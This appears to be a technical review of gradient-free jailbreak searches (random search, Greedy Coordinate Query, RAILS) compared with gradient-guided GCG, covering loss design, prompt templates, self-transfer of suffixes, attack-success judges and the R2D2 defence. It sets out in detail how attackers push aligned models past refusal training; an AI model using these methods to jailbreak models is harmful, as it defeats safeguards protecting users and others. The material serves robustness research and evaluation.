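# Gradient-Free Search for Jailbreak Suffixes: Random Search and Beam Search Compared with Gradient-Guided Attacks

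## What is an adversarial suffix, and how does gradient-guided search find one?

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that an attacker appends to a request to change how a language model responds. The usual aim is a jailbreak, in which a model trained to refuse harmful requests complies with one. The suffix often looks like gibberish because a program finds it by trial and error, and nothing in the search rewards readable text. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG uses the model's gradients, which only someone with the model's weights can compute. Random search and beam search need only the model's output probabilities, and they have matched or beaten GCG in several published comparisons even though they use less information. This matters in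 practice because some companies have exposed output probabilities through their APIs (the interfaces through which other programs query a model) while keeping the weights private.

### From tokens to a loss

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of typically tens of thousands. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Refusal training, also called safety alignment, further trains the model to make refusal the likely reply to harmful requests. This lowers the probability of a compliant reply, though never to zero, and a suffix attack is meant to raise it again.

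To do that automatically, the attacker needs a number to minimise. Zou and colleagues pick a target string, the opening of a compliant answer, and take the negative logarithm of its probability. If $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt, suffix included, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ is a target of $H$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^{\star}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1}).$$

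Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about origami. The request asks how to fold a paper crane, and the target begins "Sure, here is how". The model gives "Sure" a probability of only 0.01, because it is more likely to open with an apology, and gives each of the next three tokens a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it. The loss over these four tokens is about 4.9. A suffix that raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged cuts the loss to about 1.0. The whole reduction comes from the first token, which is why some later attacks track only that token.

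A compliant opening is only a proxy for the harmful answer the attacker wants. Zou and colleagues considered maximizing the probability of one complete harmful answer instead. They rejected this because many different answers would serve the attacker equally well, and because a full answer fits a single request, whereas they wanted a suffix that works across many. Their approach assumes that a model that has begun to comply will continue, but this can fail. For example, a suffix could tell the model to forget the question and tell a joke, which would raise the probability of "Sure" without producing a harmful answer. For that reason, their target strings restate the request. Even so, a model can produce the target and then back out or write something useless, and it can also comply in words that differ from the target. The loss can therefore guide the search, but someone still has to read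 the answers to tell whether the attack worked.

### One iteration of GCG

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot improve a suffix through small continuous changes, as one can with the pixels of an image. The attacker could instead test every replacement of a single token and keep the best. But a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow 640,000 such replacements, and measuring the loss of each takes a forward pass (one run of the model). GCG uses a two-stage search that needs far fewer forward passes.

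The first stage produces a shortlist of replacement tokens. GCG represents each suffix token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the entry for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The model converts this vector into its internal representation by ordinary arithmetic, so the loss has a derivative with respect to every entry, and these derivatives form the token gradient. Subtracting the current token's derivative from another token's gives a linear estimate of how the loss would change if the second token replaced the first. One forward pass and one backward pass (the computation that yields the gradient) produce the estimates for all 640,000 possible replacements. GCG keeps the 256 tokens with the most negative derivatives at each position, for a total of 5,120 candidates.

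In the second stage, GCG builds 512 candidates, each by picking a random position in the suffix and replacing its token with a random one from the 256 shortlisted for that position. It runs the model on each candidate to measure the true loss, and the candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix. As Zou and colleagues write the algorithm, this happens even if that candidate has a higher loss than the suffix it replaces. They ran 500 iterations, which took 500 backward passes and roughly 256,000 forward passes.

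Only the first stage needs gradients. The second stage, which uses nearly all the computation, needs only the probability of the target string. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, timed an iteration against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight chat model from 2023, at 9.2 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, or about 77 minutes for 500 iterations. They also note that the second stage is needed because the gradient describes an infinitesimal step, while a replacement jumps from one token to another, so the gradient-based estimate can be well off.

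The shortlist idea predates jailbreaks. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it to fool text classifiers by changing single characters. The paper argued that using the gradient saved computation, because one backward pass replaced a query for every possible change. The attack was also more effective than one that tried random characters. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to whole tokens and added the check by forward passes. Its aim was to find prompts that would bring out what a model already knew, for example about the sentiment of film reviews, rather than to attack the model.

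GCG differs from AutoPrompt only in where it tests replacement tokens. AutoPrompt tests them all at a single position, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. On a task where Llama-2 had to output an exact harmful string, Zou and colleagues reported success rates of 57% for GCG and 3% for AutoPrompt. Both methods rank tokens by the same gradient, so the gap came from how they distributed their forward passes.

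### Who decides that an attack worked?

Zou and colleagues reported that GCG got Vicuna-7B, another open model, to answer 99 of 100 harmful requests, and Llama-2 to answer 56 of 100. One suffix that they optimised on 25 requests together did better on Llama-2, succeeding on 84% of 100 requests not used in the optimisation. Zhao and colleagues later ran GCG on individual requests against the same Llama-2 model, with the same number of iterations and also on the first 100 items of the benchmark, and reported a success rate of 69% rather than 56%.

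These figures are attack success rates (ASR), the share of test requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. A judge is anything that takes a request and a response and returns yes or no. The two groups described their judges differently, which may or may not explain the 13-point gap. Zou and colleagues counted a reasonable attempt at the task as a success and acknowledged that a human might have to decide this. Zhao and colleagues checked for stock refusal phrases, a method they called "not a perfect measurement".

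String matching of that kind takes the least compute of the common judges. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists about thirty phrases, including "I'm sorry" and the single word "illegal", and counts an attack as successful if none of them appears in the response. This method can mistake a full answer for a refusal because it includes a legal warning, and it can count a page of nonsense as a jailbreak. The second common judge is a classifier trained for this one decision. The benchmark *HarmBench* (2024) uses a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, which reads a fixed number of tokens from each response. The third is a general chat model with a grading prompt. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-4 score responses up to 10 and counted only a 10 as a success. They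 also read the responses and found many false positives on one model, Claude 2.1.

The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges on the same 1,040 responses, which GCG had produced on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first author, who was the only human annotator, found success rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models, while the judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. String matching counted 27 responses as successes that she had rejected and missed 7 of the 48 she had accepted. The HarmBench classifier added 6 and missed 21. With one chat-model judge that graded from 1 to 5, counting grades of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only the top grade gave 1.3%. The study was not a test of GCG's strength, so the spread between judges is more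 informative than the low rates.

In the same data, Llama-2 looked like the weaker model under the HarmBench classifier (4.4% against 1.9%) but the stronger one under OpenAI's moderation tool (3.5% against 7.7%). The human labels showed no clear difference. Yet all eight judges scored a second attack, which suppresses refusal by editing the model's internal activations, 58 to 91 points higher than GCG. Differences of a few points may therefore depend on the choice of judge, though large ones can hold across judges.

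Two other audits found the judges less reliable. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human votes on 596 responses. A trained classifier caught 97% of the real successes, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was a false alarm. Three chat-model judges caught between 6% and 65%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges' accuracy on attack outputs, including GCG's, was on average barely better than chance. However, its human labellers saw only responses that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, so the sample left out most plain refusals, which any judge gets right. Even so, the paper seems right to warn that an attack that draws many responses and keeps whichever one the judge marks as a success will collect the judge's mistakes along with real successes.

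Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing success rates makes sense only when the rates estimate comparable quantities and the judge measures what the researchers say it measures. If one method gets ten restarts per request and counts the best one, while another gets a single try, their success rates don't estimate comparable quantities, whichever judge is used. A difference between gradient-guided and gradient-free search is easiest to trust when the same judge scored both on the same requests, with the same number of attempts.

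### What the attacker can see

Because of its first stage, GCG works only on models whose weights the attacker has, which in practice means open-weight models. This white-box access also allows everything that weaker access allows, so researchers can run both gradient-based and gradient-free searches on the same open model.

An attacker with grey-box access can't see the model's weights but can read its output probabilities, usually as logarithms (logprobs) and often for only the few most likely tokens. The attacker can use these to compute the loss, or at least its first term, so GCG's second stage, random search and beam search all still work. Andriushchenko and colleagues placed GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o in this group in 2024.

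The Claude models in the same study returned only generated text, which gives an attacker no loss to follow on the target itself. One workaround is a transfer attack, in which the attacker optimises a suffix on an open model and then adds it to a request to the closed one. When Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes from Vicuna and similar models in 2023, at least one worked for 87% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 2% of requests to Claude 2. They also found that success on closed models began to fall late in the optimisation, although the loss on the open models had not gone back up. The attacker can also have a second language model keep rewording the request or, where the interface allows it, write the first words of the target model's reply.

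Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, looked for alternatives to the first of GCG's two stages, which uses the gradient to rank candidate replacements. A small local model can rank them instead, or the attacker can skip the ranking and try random replacements, which takes more queries.

An attacker can skip the gradient and use random search, a much older method that Rastrigin described in 1963. It proposes a random change, keeps it if the objective improves, and otherwise discards it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, used this rule to fool image classifiers by recolouring random squares of an image. Their attack was "score-based", meaning that the attacker sees the probability of each class, which corresponds to grey-box access. In a "decision-based" attack, the attacker sees only the final label, which corresponds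 to text-only access. Square Attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries than the best recent methods of its kind on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, and on some benchmarks it beat attacks that had full use of the gradient. Part of the appeal was that some defences make gradients uninformative without making the classifier any more robust, which does not hinder a search that doesn't use gradients.

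*Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted Square Attack to prompts. Its method searched a continuous space of word embeddings, replaced each point with the nearest real tokens and measured the result. Most of its goals were harmless, such as making an image generator draw dogs when the prompt asked for a mountain. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues, three of the four researchers behind Square Attack, applied Rastrigin's rule directly to the tokens of a jailbreak suffix.

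## How does random search find a suffix from log-probabilities alone?

Random search needs only one number from the model for each suffix it tries. In the version that Andriushchenko and colleagues applied to jailbreaks, that number is the log-probability of a target token, such as "Sure", as the first token of the reply. They placed the request and the suffix inside a hand-written prompt template and sometimes started from a suffix that had worked on an easier request, but the search is the same with or without those aids:

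1. Take an initial suffix of 25 tokens and measure the log-probability of the target token.
2. Pick a random position in the suffix and replace a few adjacent tokens there with random ones from the vocabulary.
3. Run the model on the changed prompt and measure the log-probability again.
4. Keep the change if the target token has become more probable. Otherwise, restore the old suffix.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 10,000 times. If the attack still fails, start over, up to 10 times.

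Random search tests one change at a time without ranking the replacements first, while GCG ranks them by gradient and tests 512 at a time. Because random search tracks a single token, each test needs only one forward pass and a one-token reply. Reading the probability of a whole target string through an API can take a separate query for each of its tokens.

### A harmless example

The model from the earlier example refuses questions about origami and gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01 as its first token. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is −4.61. The table shows invented results for five proposals.

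| Proposal | Positions changed | Log-probability of "Sure" | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | −4.61 | 0.010 | |
| 1 | 7 to 9 | −4.83 | 0.008 | Rejected |
| 2 | 18 to 21 | −4.20 | 0.015 | Accepted |
| 3 | 3 to 4 | −4.42 | 0.012 | Rejected |
| 4 | 12 to 14 | −3.51 | 0.030 | Accepted |
| 5 | 20 to 21 | −3.47 | 0.031 | Accepted |

Proposal 3 gives a higher log-probability than the initial suffix, but the search rejects it because proposal 2 has already raised the best value to −4.20. Proposal 5 overwrites two of the tokens that proposal 2 introduced. The search records only the total for the whole suffix, not which tokens helped, so it will replace tokens that helped earlier whenever the total improves.

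Adding to a log-probability multiplies the probability. Proposal 4 adds 0.69, which doubles the probability of "Sure", while proposal 5 multiplies it by about 1.03. After five proposals, the model would still open with something else 97% of the time. If each later improvement multiplied the probability by 1.1, the search would need about 29 more improvements to bring "Sure" to 0.5.

Random search succeeds mainly because of step 4. The RandomToken baseline in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) lacks this step. In every iteration, it replaces all ten tokens of the suffix with random ones and checks whether the model now answers a question wrongly, such as whether a message is spam. It doesn't use probabilities or keep partial improvements, so its thousandth suffix is no more likely to work than its first. The same would be true of random search if it accepted every proposal.

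*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. Its blind baseline draws one random suffix for each request. A version of GCG that proposed tokens using only a predicted gradient, but accepted changes based on the true loss, found substantially more effective suffixes. The comparison is uneven because the search tried many suffixes and the baseline only one, but it does show that a random string is a poor jailbreak, so the search's success must come from the search itself.

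### Why 10,000 trials can be enough

Random search can test only a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes. Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁵, or about 10¹¹³, suffixes of 25 tokens. Changing a single token in one of these suffixes can produce about 800,000 others, and 10,000 proposals limited to such changes would cover 1.25% of them. The proposals can also change several adjacent tokens at once, and there are about 25 billion ways to replace two adjacent tokens.

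But the search doesn't have to find the best suffix, or even the best neighbour. It only has to find a change that helps. Let $p$ be the share of proposals that raise the log-probability. If the proposals are independent, the expected number of trials up to and including the first improvement is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{1}{p}.$$

If 800 of the 800,000 neighbours are improvements, $p$ is 0.001. The search then needs 1,000 trials on average to find one, and the chance of finding none in 10,000 trials is about 1 in 20,000. If only one neighbour is an improvement, the search needs 800,000 trials on average and has about a 1% chance of finding it in 10,000. Random search therefore works when many changes each help a little and fails when success depends on one exact replacement.

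This formula doesn't depend on vocabulary size. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so a 25-token suffix has 3.2 million single-token neighbours, four times as many as for Llama-2. If the same share of them are improvements, the expected wait doesn't change.

In practice $p$ will fall as the suffix improves, because there are fewer ways to improve a good suffix than a bad one, so most of the trials in a long run go toward the last few improvements. Suppose the first ten improvements take an average of 20 trials each, the next ten take 100 each and the next ten take 500 each. That is 200, 1,000 and 5,000 trials, or 6,200 in all, which fits within the limit. If $p$ then fell by another factor of five, the next ten improvements would take 25,000 trials.

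A run can also get stuck. The search never accepts a worse suffix, so it stops making progress when no available change improves the current one, even if much better suffixes are two steps away. Changing several tokens at once can help it escape, because two replacements may improve the suffix together when neither does alone. Restarting also helps. If each run succeeds with a probability of 20% and the runs are independent, at least one of ten will succeed 89% of the time, but ten runs can take up to around 100,000 trials for a single request.

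### When the log-probability is a poor guide

Random search can raise the probability of its target token without producing a jailbreak. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, reimplemented the random search, template included, and ran it on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. It succeeded on 46% of the requests to Gemma-7B and on at least 82% of the requests to every other model. On Gemma, the search easily raised the probability of the target token, but the model often refused immediately after producing it, so a better search for the same token would not have helped in those cases. This pattern appeared only with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model to be safe.

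Random search also relies on comparing two measurements, and a commercial API may return a different log-probability each time for the same prompt. When Hayase and colleagues scored one fixed prompt and one eight-token target 1,000 times on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the total log-probability had a standard deviation of 0.068. They took no measures against this noise because it was small for their own search, where the best and worst suffixes under consideration usually differed by at least 3. The noise matters more for a rule that accepts any gain, however small. At that noise level, a change as small as proposal 5 in the table would look like a loss about a third of the time. A score that is too high by chance has a more lasting effect, because later proposals then have to beat that inflated score.

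The model may also receive different tokens from the ones the search scored. A search edits a list of tokens, but a chat user sends a string, which the provider's software splits into tokens again. Hayase and colleagues give the example of a search that settles on the tokens "abc" and "def", while the tokenizer always splits "abcdef" into "abcd" and "ef". They fixed this by turning every candidate into text and splitting it again before scoring it, and they saw no effect on the success rate.

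### Greedy Coordinate Query: find the position, then the token

*FLRT* (2024) describes searches over prompts as a loop: start from the best prompt or prompts so far, change a token, measure the loss, and keep some of the results. Simple random search takes the most basic option at each step. It picks changes at random, measures one token's probability, and keeps one suffix. Later methods changed these choices.

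Hayase and colleagues changed how the search proposes. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Query, has one form that ranks candidates with a local model, known as a proxy model, and another that uses only queries to the target and draws its replacements at random. They considered the gradient in GCG "a rather weak signal", but GCG already needs so many forward passes that the extra ones a blind search takes might be unaffordable. The query-only form tries to save them as follows:

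1. At every position in the suffix, try one random replacement and measure the loss.
2. Note the position where the replacement lowered the loss the most.
3. Try a further batch of random tokens at that position only.
4. Update the suffix with the best replacement found, and repeat.

This helps if changing some positions gains more than changing others. Suppose a suffix has 20 tokens, and a random replacement lowers the loss 10% of the time at two positions and 1% of the time at the other 18. A search that picks positions at random succeeds on 1.9% of its trials, so it needs 53 trials on average to find an improvement. Searching only at one of the two good positions would take ten on average, or 30 in total if 20 trials, one per position, were enough to identify it. The actual reduction in trials is harder to predict, because one replacement is weak evidence about a position, and a good position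 will fail its only test most of the time.

AutoPrompt also concentrated its tests on one position, but it picked that position at random, and its results were much worse than GCG's. Hayase and colleagues use a few queries to choose the position, and find that they can then test a much smaller batch there than GCG does without reducing the success rate.

They tested this on Vicuna-7B, with the goal of making the model output an exact harmful string. The change roughly halved the number of loss queries GCG needed for the same success rate when the gradient was kept. The version with purely random tokens still did about 30% better than the original GCG. At least on this model, choosing a position therefore saved more loss queries than dropping the gradient added.

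The version with a proxy model also keeps a buffer of the best suffixes found so far, 128 of them in the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Each iteration modifies the best suffix and replaces the worst ones in the buffer with any better results. The buffer was used mainly to save money. The API revealed the target's log-probability one token at a time, and the loss can only grow as more tokens come in. Once a candidate's running total exceeds the loss of the worst suffix in the buffer, it cannot enter the buffer, and the attacker can stop paying to evaluate it. This cut the cost of the attack by about 30%. Genetic algorithms also keep several suffixes, but they splice them together, and the one in *GAS-Leak-LLM* (Anifer, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) scores them on the generated text, without log-probabilities.

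### RAILS: a stricter loss and a second look at the history

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, changed the other two parts of the loop, the measurement and the selection. Their method, RAILS (Random Iterative Local Search), starts from a random string and uses no template. It has a search stage and a selection stage:

1. Make 1,024 copies of the current suffix, each with a random token swap.
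2. Measure the loss of every copy, and store each copy with its loss in a history.
3. Make the copy with the lowest loss the new current suffix.
4. Repeat for 400 to 600 iterations.
5. Pick 100 suffixes from the history, generate a full response with each, and let a classifier judge the responses.
6. Use up to 20 of the suffixes that passed for the final attack.

Testing a large batch of random swaps makes up for much of the disadvantage of choosing them without gradients. For a 20-token suffix on Llama-2, 1,024 random swaps are a tiny sample of the 640,000 neighbours, but they have a 99% chance of including at least one of the best 0.45%, regardless of how the losses are distributed. However, the search makes only one move per 1,024 measurements, whereas the one-at-a-time rule might have accepted several small gains.

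Step 3 compares the copies only with one another. Like GCG, RAILS moves to the best copy even if all 1,024 are worse than the current suffix. It can therefore leave a suffix where the stricter rule of Andriushchenko and colleagues would keep the search until the next restart. The better suffix stays in the history, so RAILS doesn't lose it by moving on.

The loss addresses a weakness of the usual one, which averages over all the tokens of the target. A suffix can score well on that average by making the later tokens near certain while the first remains unlikely. But the model will never reach the later tokens if it opens with an apology. RAILS therefore adds a prefix-matching loss, which Nurlanov and colleagues call auto-regressive. For the target token $y_k$ at position $k$ and a prompt $x$, it is

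$$\ell^{k}_{\mathrm{AR}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i \text{ for some } i<k,\\[2pt] -\log p(y_k \mid x,\, y_{1:k-1}) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the token that the model itself ranks highest at position $i$ and $C$ is a large penalty, set to 100. The search minimises a mixture of this loss, with a weight of 0.9, and the usual one, with a weight of 0.1.

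The target for the origami model is again the four tokens "Sure, here is". With suffix A, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.40, just below the 0.45 it gives an apology, and gives each of the next three tokens 0.95. With suffix B, it gives "Sure" 0.55 and each of the others 0.60. The next table averages both losses over the four tokens.

| | Usual loss | Prefix-matching loss | Mixture | Opening if the model always takes its top token |
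|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | 0.27 | 75.2 | 67.7 | An apology |
| Suffix B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | The full target |

The usual loss is lower for A, even though A fails at the first token. The prefix-matching loss adds the penalty of 100 for each of the three tokens after A's mistake, so B scores much better. The first wrong token adds only its ordinary negative log-probability, so the search can detect small improvements in the token it has to fix next. Until that token is fixed, the other tokens have only a small effect, through the 0.1 weight on the usual loss. The model doesn't have to generate a response, because one forward pass over the prompt and the target gives the top-ranked token at every position.

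A model can match the target perfectly and still go on to refuse, as Gemma did, so the selection stage keeps 100 varied candidates. Half are the suffixes with the lowest losses in the whole history, and half are the best suffixes from randomly chosen iterations. Nurlanov and colleagues found that taking only the lowest losses yields many near-copies of one suffix, which tend to fail together. The mixed selection raised success in validation from about 78% to 86%.

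They measured how much each part of the method contributes by removing parts one by one, using Llama-2-7B, 20-token suffixes and a budget of 250,000 loss evaluations. The full method succeeded on 80% of requests. Without the prefix-matching loss it reached 77%, and with one final attempt instead of up to 20 it reached 78%. The bare search, with the usual loss and only one suffix taken from the optimisation, reached 42%. The margins of error are 1 to 4 points, so the prefix-matching loss may have added nothing on this model once suffix selection was in place.

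The gap between 42% and 77% is more informative. Both versions run the same search with the same loss and differ only in what happens afterwards. For about a third of the requests, the search had already visited a suffix that worked, but the ranking by loss had not selected it. A classifier found it by checking the responses to 100 candidates. This helps an attacker who can generate responses on the model, but it improves how candidates are tested rather than how they are proposed. Any search that saves its history could add the same step.

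Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the model that RAILS optimised against, but shorter ones transferred better to other models.

RAILS also gives a rough idea of how long random proposals take to succeed without a template. The first success came after an average of 12 iterations for Vicuna, 22 for Qwen, 61 for Llama-3 and 173 for Llama-2. At 1,024 measurements per iteration, that is about 12,000 measurements for Vicuna and 177,000 for Llama-2. The Llama-2 count also varied widely between requests, and its average is higher than the roughly 100,000 trials that Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed across all restarts. Part of the difference may come from the batches, which use many measurements for each accepted change. But the starting point can also matter a great deal. Hayase and colleagues' proxy-guided search produced only 2 of 20 target strings when it started from random tokens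 with a budget of one dollar per string. Repeating the target string in the initial prompt produced 28% of the full set of 574 before the search began.

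## How much of random search's success comes from the prompt template and the starting suffix?

In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported success rates of 96% to 100% on every model whose log-probabilities they could read. Their attack ran random search inside a hand-written prompt template. On the more resistant models, the search started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request, which they call self-transfer. They tested several models with one, two and then all three of these parts, so their results show roughly how much each part added. All the tests used the same 50 requests from AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG, so each request accounts for two percentage points. GPT-4 judged whether each attack succeeded.

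### What the template adds

The template surrounds the request and the suffix with a list of rules. These specify how the answer should begin and how it should be laid out, and they discourage the usual wording of a refusal. Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned these rules one by one on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They changed the template for some other models, but never for individual requests.

The template alone succeeded on all 50 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Nemotron-4-340B, 49 of 50 to Vicuna-13B and 45 of 50 to Phi-3-Mini, so random search could add little or nothing on these models. The near-perfect results on them are evidence about the template, not the search. The models in the table were harder to attack.

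| Model | Template alone | With random search | With random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |
| GPT-4o, default template | 0% | little improvement | not reported |
| GPT-4o, custom template | 72% | not reported | 100% |

(The paper's text gives 48% for Llama-2 with random search, a difference of one request.)

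The template may have helped random search on the two Llama models even though it scored 0% on its own. Suppose the origami model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.0001 after a plain request and 0.01 when the request is inside a template. The model still opens with something else 99% of the time, so the template alone would score close to 0%, but the search starts with "Sure" 100 times more likely. If each accepted change multiplies the probability by 1.1, the search needs about 48 fewer accepted changes. The paper doesn't include a run of random search without the template, so its results can't tell us how much the template helped.

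The template can also help in two ways that the starting probability doesn't reflect. First, the search tracks only the first token of the reply, so whether the model then answers the request depends on the rest of the prompt. Second, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so the search had no score to improve if "Sure" wasn't among them. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it was often easy to bring a chosen token into the top 20 by asking for it in the prompt.

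The results on GPT-4o show how much can depend on the template's wording. Adding random search to the default template barely helped. A custom template, with its rules split between the system prompt and the user's message, raised the success rate to 72% before any automated search, so a suffix could add at most 14 of the 50 requests. The researchers had refined this template by hand on a single request, guided by log-probabilities. Random search uses the same signal, so in effect a person had already done some of the searching.

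The measured benefit of random search also depends on the judge. On Gemma, the template alone had a success rate of 20% with GPT-4 as the judge and 46% with string matching. Adding random search raised these rates to 84% and 86%, a gain of 64 points with GPT-4 and 40 with string matching. The template may have inflated the 46% because it discourages the phrases that string matching looks for.

The Claude models provide a cleaner test of the suffix, because the researchers could not run the search on them and instead reused a suffix from GPT-4. With the rules in the system prompt and one attempt per request, the template succeeded on 92% of requests to Claude 2.0 without the suffix and 90% with it. The suffix raised the rate from 48% to 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2% to 70% on Claude 3 Sonnet, where nearly all the successes depended on it.

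### Starting from a suffix that already worked

For self-transfer, the attacker first runs random search on a request the model is less likely to refuse. The attacker then uses the resulting suffix, instead of the usual one, as the starting point for a harder request. Sometimes it works immediately, and otherwise the search continues from it. Suffixes also transferred to some extent between Llama-2 models of different sizes, but Andriushchenko and colleagues got the best results by repeating the procedure for each size.

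On Llama-2-7B, self-transfer doubled the number of successes, from 25 requests to 50. On Llama-3, random search had already succeeded on every request, so self-transfer could only make it faster. The paper's convergence curves, which track the average log-probability of "Sure" and the success rate, show that the search needed far fewer iterations with self-transfer. Most requests then took fewer than 200 iterations, and fewer than 10% took as many as 4,000. On Llama-3, 4,000 iterations took 20.9 minutes on one A100, so 200 would take about a minute.

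Self-transfer can work because a suffix optimised on one request often has some effect on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each optimised on a single request, and found that most worked on at least 2% of 741 harmful instructions. That threshold is low, and the suffixes varied widely in strength, so an attacker may have to try several before finding a good one to reuse. The easier request may not have to resemble the harder one closely. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) optimised 10,000 suffixes per model and found that similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix would transfer.

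A good starting suffix also helps gradient-guided search. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) started GCG from a suffix for a different harmful question, and the loss fell faster than when GCG started from random tokens. GCG would therefore probably gain some of the benefit that random search got from self-transfer.

Hayase and colleagues found an even stronger effect of the starting point when they tried to make GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct output an exact string. Random starts mostly failed, while repeating the target string in the initial prompt solved 28% of cases before any search. This advantage comes from the model's tendency to continue repetitions and wouldn't carry over to a request that needs an answer, so the 28% is weak evidence about jailbreaks. The result does show that a success rate measured after a search can include cases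 that were solved before the search began.

In the same experiment, the attack used 20-token prompts and succeeded on 97.9% of targets of up to 20 tokens, but it did much worse on longer ones. A longer target doesn't fit into the initial prompt even once, which weakens the start, but 20 tokens may also be too few to encode it. Hayase and colleagues reran 39 failures with 40-token prompts and twice the budget, and all of them succeeded. This fits both explanations, because a longer prompt has room for the target and also gives the search more tokens to change.

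They contrast this with attacks on image classifiers, where the starting point barely affects the success rate, and conclude that attacks on language models are still relatively weak. If a search succeeds from one starting point and fails from another, the failure may be due to the search rather than the model's robustness.

### R2D2: a defence that a different template defeated

*HarmBench* introduced a defence called R2D2, which trains a model against GCG. The *HarmBench* researchers kept a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and repeated the following steps 500 times:

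1. Take eight prompts from the pool and improve each one with five iterations of GCG against the current model.
2. Train the model to give the target strings a lower probability after these prompts and to give a fixed refusal a higher one.
3. Train it on ordinary conversations as well, so that it stays useful.

The training also reset 20% of the pool every 50 steps to keep the prompts varied. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the trained model, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B. The training helped less against attacks that differed from GCG, including some in which another language model writes the prompt.

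Andriushchenko and colleagues tested random search on R2D2, a model whose defence was built on a gradient-guided attack. Their standard template alone succeeded on 8% of the 50 requests. Adding random search and a better starting suffix from self-transfer raised this to 12%, a gain of two requests.

They then switched to a template that includes an example of a compliant answer for the model to imitate. The template alone succeeded on 90% of requests, and adding random search raised the rate to 100%. They attribute this to R2D2 having learned to refuse prompts with a particular structure, a request followed by an adversarial suffix, which the new template doesn't follow.

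These results support that explanation. Dropping the gradient while keeping a similar prompt format achieved almost nothing, whereas changing the format defeated the defence before any search began. Any search after that could succeed on at most the five remaining requests. The new template scored 0% by itself on Llama-2-7B, so it was not simply stronger in general. However, it also changed how the reply begins, from "Sure" to "Step". R2D2's training had lowered the probability of specific target strings, so the new opening may have contributed along with the new format.

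*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) ran something close to the reverse experiment, applying R2D2-style training to three small models with the templated random search as the training attack instead of GCG. Random search's success rate fell to 0%, and that of AutoPrompt, which uses gradients, fell to nearly zero on average. But PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, still succeeded 21% of the time, and Crescendo, which spreads a request over several turns of conversation, worked almost as well as before. Training against a gradient-free attack therefore also protected the models against a gradient-guided one, but attacks with a different kind of prompt still worked.

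### The case for adapting the attack to the model

Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that researchers should adapt attacks to each model, because no single approach worked well on all of them. The template with an example worked on R2D2 but did not work by itself on Llama-2. On Claude 2.0, moving the rules from the user's message to the system prompt raised the template's success rate from 6% to 92%. A fixed set of attacks can miss such weaknesses and make a model look safer than it is. The best attack in *HarmBench*'s fixed set had a 61% success rate on R2D2, although on different requests and with a different judge.

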